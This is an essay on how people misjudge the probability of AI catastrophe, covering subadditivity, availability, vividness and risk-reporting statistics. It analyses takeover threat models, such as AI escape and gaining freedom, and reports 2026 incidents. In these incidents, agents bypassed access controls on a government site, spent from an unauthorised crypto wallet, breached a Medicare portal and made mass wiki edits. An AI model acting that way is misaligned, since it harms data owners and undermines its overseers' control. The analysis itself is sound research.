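The left-hand inequality means that naming the possibilities adds support or leaves it unchanged. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky added the right-hand one in 1997, after finding that people often give two possibilities a lower total probability when they judge them together than when they judge each separately. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes one of Rottenstreich and Tversky's examples. One group judged the chance that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" and gave a higher median answer. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity, meaning that the whole is given a lower probability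 than the sum of its parts.

In Tversky and Koehler's best-known example, people on average put the probability that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. When people judged the natural causes separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, or 73% in total.

People don't simply overrate whatever a question asks about. If they did, their estimates for the two sides of a two-way split would add up to more than 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students about a patient who had had a heart attack. Half of them judged the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

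Experienced doctors did much worse when a patient's future was divided into four possible outcomes. In Tel Aviv, each of 52 physicians judged the probability of one of these outcomes for the same patient. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for surviving the stay but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, yet the averages add up to 164%. Forgetting the other outcomes can't explain this, because every doctor knows that a patient might live for five years. The doctors seem to have given extra weight to whichever outcome they were asked about. Each average was also higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature.

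So unpacking can correct an estimate or inflate it. A doctor who had overlooked appendicitis has good reason to raise the estimate for "none of the above", but merely drawing attention to a period of survival gives no reason to think it more likely. Similarly, a list of routes to C should raise a reader's estimate if it includes a serious route the reader had missed, but not if it only repeats routes the reader had already counted.

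### When a list makes the event seem less likely

A longer description of an event doesn't always raise its estimated probability. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples made no difference to the estimate, while naming atypical ones lowered it. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

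The original version of support theory can't explain this. The researchers suggest that people interpret a category narrowly, by thinking of a few examples. "A disease" makes people think of common fatal diseases, but a list that starts with cirrhosis may stop them from thinking of those. Adding "or any other disease" apparently does little to change that.

The variety of the examples also affects probability estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked Italians how likely a businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Over four experiments with 1,115 participants, descriptions with more varied examples got higher estimates. In a small pilot study, the description without any examples got estimates between the other two.

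If the same is true of AI, an advocate who illustrates C with nanotechnology, hypnotic speeches and hijacked satellites could leave listeners less worried than one who gives no examples. Listing three versions of a cyberattack might also worry them less than listing one cyberattack, one gradual loss of control and one military accident. None of the experiments here tested warnings about AI, but anyone writing such a list should probably include the dullest and most typical routes.

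Putting a number beside each route can also backfire by making the outcome seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite, then asked them to mark how likely this seemed on an unnumbered slider, scored from 0 to 100. The average mark was 56 when the text gave only the total. It rose to 61 when the text also named seven kinds of flea that carried the infection, and fell to 48 when it gave the chance of infection from each kind, such as 8%. In another experiment, participants read about a drug with a 70% chance of causing a headache through one protein. The headache seemed less likely when they read that the drug also had a 0.001% chance of causing it through another protein, even though this made the total chance larger.

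These people already knew the total, so the experiments measured how large a known probability felt, which is a different task from estimating C. Still, a report that gives "2%" for each of ten routes may make the risk feel smaller than one that only names them.

### Totals that come out too high

People sometimes say they would pay more to insure against part of a risk than against all of it. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, asked people what they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. The average was $14.12 for a policy covering death from terrorism and $12.03 for one covering death for any reason. The second policy pays out whenever the first does, so it can't be worth less.

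The $2 difference is small, but people would also pay $10.31 for a third policy that covered mechanical failure, so the two narrow policies together would have brought in about twice as much as the one that covered both risks. These prices don't directly measure how likely people thought each risk was, because someone may pay extra for terrorism cover out of fear while thinking terrorism very unlikely. The choices were also hypothetical, though Johnson and colleagues give examples from real insurance markets that suggest the same effects there.

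Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has long studied experts' political forecasts, measured probabilities directly when he tested a method that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence (Econlib 2006). The consultants ask clients to "stretch their conceptions of the possible" and write full stories about several different futures. Tetlock had his experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas usually forecast better than those committed to one big theory, but they showed this effect more strongly, apparently because they were more willing to take each new story seriously.

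Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar effect when experts looked back at history. Those who worked through specific ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent gave that outcome a higher probability.

The experts' mistake was easy to spot because their scenarios covered every possibility, so their probabilities had to add up to 100%. The routes to C cover only part of what might happen. If a team gives ten routes 2% each when each should get 0.2%, the total is 20% instead of 2%, and nothing about 20% looks wrong. The team could check its estimate by listing the ways humanity keeps control in the same detail. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise recommend that doctors compare possibilities at similar levels of detail and unpack the alternatives to the favoured diagnosis.

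A list of routes can also produce a high total just because it is long. Suppose people are reluctant to give any route less than 1%. A hundred independent routes at 1% each have a 63% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. If the right figure for each is 0.01%, the chance is about 1%. Hardly anyone can tell by intuition whether a strange scenario deserves 1% or 0.01%, so an advocate can push the total up by adding scenarios, much as a sceptic can push it down by adding stages.

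### How much ten routes add up to

Even if every number on the list is right, the total depends on how the routes are related. Suppose ten routes to C each have a 2% chance. The total can't be below the chance of the most likely route or above the sum of all their chances, so it is between 2% and 20%.

| How the ten routes are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| All happen together or none does | 2% |
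| All need a condition with a 4% chance, and each then has a 50% chance | 4% |
| All need a condition with a 20% chance, and each then has a 10% chance | 13% |
| Independent | 18% |
| No two can both happen | 20% |

In the independent case, the chance that at least one route happens is one minus the chance that none of the ten does, or 1 − 0.98¹⁰. The third row is the 20% chance of the shared condition times the chance of at least one route given that condition, or 20% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In both rows with a shared condition, each route still has a 2% chance overall, so someone who looked only at the list couldn't tell these rows from the independent case.

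The shared condition might be that advanced AI is hard to control, or that companies give it a lot of power. If C can't happen without that condition, adding routes can't raise C's total probability above the probability of the condition. A team with limited time would then learn more by studying the condition than by thinking of an eleventh route.

Engineers have learned to look for shared causes because of failures they hadn't expected. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Suppose, for illustration, that each system had a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all five failing together would be 1 in ten billion. A shared cause with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling all five would raise that to at least 1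 in 1,000. The shared cause made disaster more likely here because disaster required all five systems to fail. When any one of ten routes is enough to cause disaster, overlap between them makes the total probability lower than it would be if they were independent.

### Sotala's case that AI catastrophe has many routes

Kaj Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) responds to the objection that an AI catastrophe would need a long chain of events. A disjunctive risk is one that any of several events could cause. Sotala argues that most of the supposed links in the chain could happen in more than one way. An AI might become dangerous by rapidly improving itself, or one powerful skill might be enough, such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people. Many AI systems might also gradually gain power together. An AI might escape from its developers,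 or they might release it because they trust it, because their competitors are releasing theirs or because they have little left to lose.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses C because one story about it is flawed. A secure laboratory stops an AI from escaping, but it doesn't stop a company from deliberately giving its AI access to the outside world.

But Sotala's alternatives are mostly alternatives within a stage, and a catastrophe still requires every stage. An AI has to be capable enough, have enough freedom to act, and behave in a way that leads to catastrophe. Suppose there are four independent ways for a capable AI to gain freedom, each with a 40% chance. The chance of at least one is 87%, and a fifth would raise it only to 92%. If such an AI has a 10% chance of trying to take control, the chance of this kind of catastrophe stays below 10% no matter how many ways there are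 to gain freedom. These ways also overlap, since competition could lead a company both to trust its AI too easily and to feel that it has little to lose, so the chance of at least one would be lower than 87%.

Sotala also defines catastrophe more broadly than C. He counts any disaster that kills at least ten million people, about one in 800 people alive today, and an AI could cause one without permanently taking control from humanity. Adding up the probabilities of all his routes would therefore overstate the probability of C, even if each one were correct. Sotala makes a strong case against relying on a single route, but showing that the total probability is high would require separate evidence about the conditions the routes share.

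Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reversed the argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He argued that a good outcome needs many things to go right, including a solution to the technical problem of control, organisations that use it well and a world that lets them. On this view, we should multiply the probabilities of the stages of survival rather than those of disaster. But this can mislead in the same ways. If powerful AI systems turn out not to seek power, for example, humanity could keep control without solving the control problem.

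### Losing to a stronger player

People can sometimes forecast an outcome without listing the routes to it. In 1980, Slovic and colleagues reported that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for a new dam. That figure includes failures from causes no engineer had thought of, because it counts failed dams whatever the reason.

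Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* makes a more ambitious argument of this type with chess. He writes that he couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a weaker player, but could confidently predict that Kasparov would win. Someone who could predict every move would have to play as well as Kasparov. When a sceptic asks exactly how an AI would take over, people who worry about C often make the same point with a chess program. They say that we should expect to be unable to name the winning move of a much stronger opponent.

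The argument works in chess because chess players have a record. The Elo system, which rates players by their results, predicts that a player rated d points below an opponent will score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player 400 points behind should score about 9% and a player 800 points behind about 1%. These predictions rest on many past games, and none of them requires anyone to know the moves. Chess also has fixed rules, equal starting positions and opponents who are certainly trying to beat each other.

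AI systems already beat people at many tasks, but nobody has rated AI's skill in a contest against humanity. Such a contest has no agreed moves or starting position, and an AI might not be playing against us at all. Skill also matters less in some contests than in others. The best possible player can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because a player who makes no mistakes can always force at least a draw. Even in chess, a strong player who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker one.

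In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the inference that greater intelligence would let AI defeat humans. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can limit how much of it AI systems get. They also expect AI to have little advantage over trained people at some of the skills a takeover would need, such as forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Humans would also have AI tools, so they might not have to face a hostile AI unaided.

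Yudkowsky would reply that the real world offers far more possible moves than noughts and crosses, so a cleverer agent has more chances to find one its opponents didn't know existed. That is a good reason to expect unlisted routes, but it doesn't make up for the missing record, because a world with more possible moves also differs more from the games in which anyone has measured skill.

The chess argument works best as a reply to "you can't tell me how it would happen, so it won't". It gives little evidence about whether anyone will build an AI that is both far more capable than humanity and opposed to it. In Carlsmith's estimate, the argument mainly affects the fifth premise, that the damage grows into a permanent loss of human power. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 95% would raise his original total from about 5% to 12%. Going much higher would require larger probabilities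 for the four earlier premises, and a chess game gives no evidence about those.

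## Asking why an example comes to mind

People who have neither a record like a chess rating nor a full list of routes often judge a risk by the examples they can think of. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this shortcut the availability heuristic, which means judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who wonders how common divorce is in their town, for example, starts thinking of divorced acquaintances and bases an estimate on how quickly the names come. They don't have to finish the search, because a sense that it would be easy is enough.

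People are good at sensing how easily examples will come to mind. In one experiment, students had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as four-legged animals, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers students actually produced. So when the heuristic fails, the more likely cause is a mismatch between what is in memory and what is in the world.

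The two usually match fairly well, since things that happen often leave more memories. But a case can go missing at two points. A person may never hear of it, or may hear of it and forget. The number of examples someone can recall is therefore roughly

cases × share heard of × share remembered.

If a person hears of the same share of two kinds of event, memory gives a fair comparison of how common they are. Suppose instead that a town has 10 house fires and 200 bad falls in a year, and a resident hears of 80% of the fires but only 2% of the falls. The resident knows of eight fires and four falls, and concludes that fires are twice as common as falls, although falls are actually twenty times as common as fires.

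Tversky and Kahneman also showed that memory can distort a comparison even when people have heard every case. They played people a recording of 39 names, with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or the reverse. Listeners who tried to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

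In their best-known test, people judged whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often at the start of a word or in third place. Of 152 people, 105 favoured the start for most of the five letters tested, although all five are more common in third place. It is easier to think of words by their first letter. But Tversky and Kahneman chose those five from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place. For most consonants, judging by how easily words come to mind gives the right answer. The test proves that the heuristic can fail, but because the letters were selected this way, it can't show that memory usually misleads.

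In the experiment with names, people could have based their judgments on how easily names came to mind or on how many they had recalled. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking people to describe either six or twelve times they had behaved assertively. Most people can think of six without much trouble but struggle to reach twelve. Those who described twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, despite having twice as many examples.

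The effect has held up, though in a weaker form. In 2018, Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson combined the results of 142 papers and found a medium-sized average effect, though selective publication seemed to have inflated it by up to a third. The feeling of ease seemed to account for only a third to a half of the effect. If the effect also occurs in forecasting, a team that has to think of twelve ways for AI to take control might finish less worried than a team that has to think of three, because the last few were hard to find.

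### Judging causes of death

The most influential evidence that availability distorts judgments of real risks comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). They told one group of about 40 people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from 40 other causes. The table gives the geometric means of some of the answers.

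| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 |

This group overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common ones. That pattern may have little to do with memorable examples, since people who are unsure of a number that could be anywhere from one to a million tend to guess towards the middle.

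Availability is a better explanation for a second pattern, in which people gave very different estimates for causes of death that were about equally common. To measure it, Lichtenstein and colleagues drew a curve through all the answers and looked at which causes lay above or below it. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as floods and homicide, and underestimate "quiet killers" such as asthma and diabetes. Most retellings omit that "overestimate" here means an estimate above the curve, not above the true number. People put homicide at less than half its true number, but it counts as overestimated because the curve predicted only about 4,000 deaths for a cause that common.

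The researchers also went through 184 days of their local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, from 1975. It reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes. Nationally, suicide was more common than homicide, so if local rates were similar, the newspaper was about 12 times as likely to report a given homicide as a given suicide. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared this newspaper with one from the other side of the country and found much the same bias in both. The newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many people.

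These findings seemed to fit together. Newspapers report dramatic deaths, and readers remember them and so think they are common. This explanation became standard in textbooks, but the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) points out that it can be traced to a single study.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death by combining the 1978 data with two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland, that covered the same causes. The media overrepresented dramatic causes in all three countries, but people overestimated them relative to other causes only in the American data. Together, the results were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to people's errors as if it did, which is a moderate likelihood ratio. The datasets were small, with 74, 45 and 85 people, and Pachur compared only how people ranked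 the causes, so he could have missed subtler errors. Still, most of the eight further datasets, which had no measure of media coverage, also showed no sign of the effect.

The number of deaths people knew of from each cause among their relatives, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates in all three countries. So people seem to judge frequency from examples, as the availability heuristic says, but apparently give less weight to those from the news. That is sensible, because deaths among acquaintances followed the true frequencies somewhat more closely than media coverage did.

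Another possible explanation for these judgments is that people estimate how common a cause of death is by how much they dread it. Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann compared the two explanations in 2012, in the study that supplied the Swiss data. Overall, deaths among acquaintances predicted people's judgments better than dread did. Dread mattered relatively more when people judged how risky something felt, or how much society should spend to prevent a death from it, than when they estimated the number of deaths. A safety team that asks its members how worried they are about C, a permanent AI takeover by 2050, may therefore rank it differently from a team that asks how probable it is.

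A sample drawn from acquaintances is also very small. At American death rates from the 1970s, someone who keeps up with 300 people for ten years would expect to hear of about three deaths from stroke, and would have about a 3% chance of hearing of even one from asthma. That is enough to show that strokes are common, but not to distinguish a cause that kills 2,000 Americans a year from one that kills 20.

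Simply warning people about availability doesn't seem to help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people 19 badly misjudged pairs of causes of death, along with the average answer from an earlier experiment, and asked them to improve on it. Some also read an explanation of how publicity and memorable details distort these judgments. Those who read the explanation improved on 53.8% of the answers, compared with 52.4% for those who hadn't. A reader who knows that the newspaper exaggerates homicide still doesn't know by how much, or how many people die of diabetes.

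### Risks with no past

A new technology can cause a kind of harm that nobody has seen, in which case people who search their memory for an example will find none. C is an extreme case because a permanent loss of control can happen only once, so nobody will ever have a set of examples to consult.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people facing an event like this try to construct a story that leads to it. If no reasonable story comes to mind, they think the event impossible or very unlikely, and if one story is especially compelling, they think it probable. Their estimate therefore depends partly on what they can imagine. People tend to consider only simple stories in which most things stay as they are, and past experience limits what they can imagine. Robert Kates, who studied how people manage land that floods, found that the worst recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses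 they worried about.

Stories about a conflict are also prone to what Tversky and Kahneman call the fallacy of initiative, the tendency to credit an opponent with less imagination than oneself. This may be why a mediocre chess player finds so many new possibilities on switching sides. Someone who imagines an AI takeover from the defenders' side may think of a dozen ways to stop it but only one or two ways for the AI to respond. Someone who has spent years imagining the AI's moves could make the opposite mistake and forget that governments and companies would respond too. Tversky and Kahneman offered this as a hypothesis and didn't test it on forecasts.

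People who have no real examples to recall may draw on fiction. Tversky and Kahneman write that many people must have thought an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one. The film contains no new information about missiles. Bostrom extends this idea to the whole future with his "good-story bias", the habit of overrating futures that make good plots. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor, and he suggests giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

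This is good advice about how to divide C's probability among the routes to it. Bostrom adds that the correction might also raise the total probability of all existential risks. That depends on whether the dull routes gain more probability than the dramatic ones lose, which the bias itself doesn't settle, and a dull route can also be very improbable.

The strength of the bias is also uncertain. The Swiss participants could include films and novels when they listed deaths they remembered from the media, and these memories didn't predict their estimates. Perhaps people discount fiction about as well as they discount the news. But those participants could also draw on real deaths, whereas nobody has a real AI takeover to compare with the films. Some people may discount fiction too much. A listener who dismisses C because it sounds like *The Terminator* is treating the film as evidence against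 the event, but film-makers would have wanted to show a robot uprising whether or not one was likely.

### The incidents of 2026

Since the summer of 2026, there have been plenty of real examples of AI agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI systems by mid-October. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment, even though its written reasoning had raised the question of whether it had permission.

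The case that caused the most trouble in Australia was a breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained access in June and the government didn't learn of it until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

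One such case is enough to refute the claim that AI agents never do these things, but estimating how often they do takes much more evidence. Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician who notices that nearly all the suicidal patients he can remember were severely depressed, and concludes that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. He should be asking what share of depressed patients attempt it, but those who never did are much harder to remember. Similarly, agent runs in which nothing went wrong don't make the news, but nobody can calculate a rate without counting them.

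For a company's disclosures, the earlier formula becomes

published cases = runs × share that go wrong × share noticed × share of those published.

Suppose there were 100 million runs, and the company noticed and published half of the bad ones. Nineteen published cases would mean 38 bad runs, or one in 2.6 million. If there were instead one million runs and the company noticed and published 1% of the bad ones, the same 19 cases would mean 1,900 bad runs, or about one in 530. Both scenarios are invented, but a count of 19 is compatible with either, and their rates of bad runs differ by a factor of 5,000.

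The share of cases that OpenAI notices has been changing. The four cases it published in October all happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. Cases may have become rarer since then, because OpenAI says it has stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation, but it may not have found some of the autumn's cases yet. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all of its evaluation traffic and all of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. This could make the count rise even while behaviour improves.

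How a company chooses which incidents to publish matters just as much. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The public learned of this from outside researchers. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That may be a reasonable way to choose what engineers elsewhere should read about, but a list that leaves out repeats can't measure frequency, because even the most common kind of misbehaviour might appear on it only once.

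OpenAI has since adopted a disclosure framework. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, it covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The first six reports under it all came from training or evaluation. A company's hospital records, however, are exposed to agents doing ordinary work, under different instructions and safeguards from those in training or evaluation. This limits what the safety team can learn from the reports about E, a large data loss caused by an agent with routine access.

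Disclosure of events like these is also still largely voluntary in the United States. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed there so far wouldn't cover them. A company that publishes nothing appears to have a perfect record, so comparing OpenAI's 19 cases with zero from such a competitor would mostly measure how willing each company is to disclose.

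The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that Australia plans to make reporting AI breaches compulsory. If the number of known breaches jumps in the rule's first year, much of the increase may come from the rule rather than from more breaches. Wei and Heim list several ways in which systems for reporting AI incidents differ, including who has to report, which incidents count and whether anyone enforces the duty. Counts from two systems are comparable only if the systems are alike in these respects or someone can correct for the differences.

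Knowing the total number of cases doesn't give a reliable rate if those cases are unusual. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems, or about one in 260. But users had chosen to share these transcripts on the social network X, and people are much more likely to share a conversation in which the AI did something alarming than a routine one. The report also found that incidents rose 4.9-fold in six months. Agents may have become worse behaved, but more people may also have been using them, or posting about them once the subject was in the news.

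A random sample would give a better estimate. If a company sampled 10,000 agent runs and careful reviewers found three in which the agent had exceeded its permissions, the estimated rate would be about 0.03%, though uncertain because it rests on so few cases. The sample would contain hardly any memorable stories, but the safety team would learn more from it about how often agents misbehave than from all 19 published stories.

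Until someone publishes a sample like that, a reader can still ask who selected an example, out of how many cases, and whether they would have heard of the others. Journalists and the Australian government publicized the Medicare breach, but the number of agent runs it was drawn from is unknown. Most readers would probably have heard if an agent had been caught breaking into another country's national health system, so they have some reason to think that known breaches of that kind are rare. They would almost certainly not have heard if an agent had broken into a plumbing firm's customer records, so they can conclude very little about plumbing firms from the lack of such stories.

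## Adjusting for vivid wording and for distance

Even a fairly chosen example can be worded vividly or dully, and the danger it illustrates can be two years away or twenty-four. If vivid wording and near dates reliably raise people's estimates, a careful reader should lower their estimates for vivid warnings of near dangers and raise them for dull warnings of distant ones. Someone who worries about C might even multiply their estimate of it, since few warnings are as abstract and remote. The size of the correction should depend on the size of these effects, and later studies have found several of them to be far smaller than the famous experiments suggested.

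### Vivid messages

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) reports that most studies of vividness rely on a definition that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross gave in 1980. They called information vivid if it attracts attention and excites the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, "concrete and imagery-provoking", and close to the listener in time, in space or through the senses. A photograph of a neighbour's flooded kitchen, for example, fits every part of this definition. Because the definition includes nearness, an experiment based on it can't always show whether a message worked because people could picture it or because it concerned something close to them.

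Nisbett and Ross argued that vivid information influences people's inferences and behaviour more than dull information does. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". In 1988, they and two colleagues reported experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more than the dull ones did. A reader who notices how gripping a warning is may therefore overestimate how much it has swayed other people.

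Blondé and Girandola did find an effect of vividness when they combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. In each experiment, some people received a dull message and others a vivid one, such as a message with a photograph instead of a scientific diagram, or one person's story instead of statistics. The average effect was d = 0.31 on attitudes and d = 0.39 on intentions.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.31, a randomly chosen person who saw the vivid message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who saw the dull one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages worked equally well. If the safety team's estimates for E had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of this size would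 raise the average estimate by about 3 points.

That last example assumes that vividness affects probability estimates as much as it affects attitudes, and these experiments can't show whether it does. They measured persuasion, through how much people liked a product or whether they planned to stop smoking. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung may decide to quit because the picture is horrible, without changing their estimate of the chance of getting cancer.

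Even as measures of persuasion, the averages are probably too high. They fell to 0.17 and 0.22 when Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results. Blondé and Girandola also dropped 30 of the 57 suitable articles they found, because they couldn't get the full text or the articles lacked the necessary data. They left out any study that reported a non-significant result without giving its averages. Such studies are the most likely to have found little or no effect, so leaving them out pushes the average up.

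Publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes and shelve failures, pushes it up too. In an experiment with two groups of 16 people, a difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if d is at least 0.72. If only significant results get published, every published experiment of that size will report a fairly large effect, even if the true one is 0.1. One sign of this bias is that small studies report bigger effects than large ones.

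Blondé and Girandola saw signs of publication bias when they plotted their studies. A formal test gave p-values of 0.07 and 0.09, just above the 0.05 threshold, and they concluded that the bias was unlikely. That seems too confident, because a test based on a few dozen studies can easily miss a real bias. Leaving out the smallest experiments lowered the averages to 0.22 and 0.32. Bartos, Maier and colleagues (2023) report in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* that this problem is common. They add that most methods of adjusting for publication bias work badly under some research conditions, so nobody can simply subtract it.

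Two further results suggest that the averages overstate how much vivid wording strengthens a warning. Vividness changed attitudes less when the topic was negative, such as a disease, than when it was positive, such as a product for sale. Effects on intentions were weaker in experiments that compared concrete with abstract material than in the others, and stronger in those that used personal testimony.

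The effects ranged from −0.46 to 2.22. The negative effect came from a message by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly arguing that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats. The vivid version said that publicity would give "these foaming martyrs" what they wanted, and it persuaded people less than the dull version. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, suggest that the image undermined the argument. People who imagine a terrorist threatening their flight will probably want the airline to tell them about the threat.

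Smith and Shaffer then varied how well vivid images fitted the arguments. They gave 45 students health messages, including the argument that alcohol slows a person's reactions. One vivid version warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other said that reactions slow "to a snail's pace". Students rated the two about equally vivid. But those who read the first version, whose images fitted the arguments, later recalled an average of 6.5 arguments, compared with 4.2 for readers of either the snail version or a dull version.

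Fit doesn't seem to explain the variation in persuasion, since Blondé and Girandola found no reliable difference between fitting and unfitting details across their studies. A fixed discount for vividness would therefore be the wrong size for most messages, and some would need an adjustment in the opposite direction. For example, a warning about AI illustrated with a red-eyed robot might easily make C sound sillier.

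### Changing only the words

Vivid messages usually differ from dull ones in content as well as style. A patient's story, for example, contains facts that a table of statistics leaves out. Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke tried to change only the wording, and reported in 2010 that 46 people thought trivia statements more likely to be true when they were worded concretely. The false claim that Dickens "wrote" the play *Miss Sara Sampson*, for instance, seemed truer than the claim that it "is by" him. The idea is that an action verb calls up a picture that feels easy to verify.

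The effect was dz = 0.48. This version of Cohen's d is for experiments in which the same people judge both kinds of statement. It divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the individual differences, so it isn't directly comparable with an ordinary d. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly have been from 0.19 to 0.78. Other researchers nevertheless built on the finding in work on political persuasion and eyewitness testimony.

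Henderson and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, with 246 people in classrooms and 220 online. Both were registered replications, so the team committed to a method and an analysis before collecting data. The original researchers helped. The effects were 0.08 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), concrete statements averaged 3.57 and abstract ones 3.54 in the classrooms, and the gap online was the same size.

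The student raters' scores showed that the change in wording was more than slight. The classroom result would be about 3.5 times as probable if concrete wording didn't help as it would be if the effect were roughly the original size. For the online result, the ratio was only about 2, which is weak evidence.

Henderson and colleagues also checked whether concrete wording has more effect on statements about nearby places. They replaced some statements about faraway places with local ones, so that a claim about the number of bridges in Hamburg became one about surveillance cameras in London. They found no reliable difference between local and distant statements. In the classrooms, concrete wording added 0.06 points to local statements and 0.02 to distant ones. Online, it added 0.05 to local statements and 0.06 to distant ones.

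We can use these figures to make a rough guess at how much wording should matter to the safety team. If the six-point scale runs evenly from 0% to 100%, an advantage of 0.03 points is 0.6 of a percentage point for statements that people think are about 50% likely. That is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.02 in Bayes' rule, which would raise an estimate of 2% for C to 2.05%. An effect as large as the original would raise it to about 2.3%, if people's answers varied as much as they did in the replication.

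Nobody has tested this on probabilities as low as 2%, and trivia about Dickens may be a poor model for warnings about AI. Still, doubling the estimate for C would be justified only if wording had a much larger effect than anyone has found by changing the words alone.

### Near and far

Construal-level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, links abstract thinking to four kinds of psychological distance: time, space, social closeness and likelihood. A guest invited to a wedding next year may think of celebration and love, but the day before the wedding is probably thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

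The most common test of how abstractly people are thinking is the Behavior Identification Form, which lists 25 everyday activities. For each one, people choose between a description of how it is done and a description of why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who choose the purpose more often are supposed to be thinking more abstractly.

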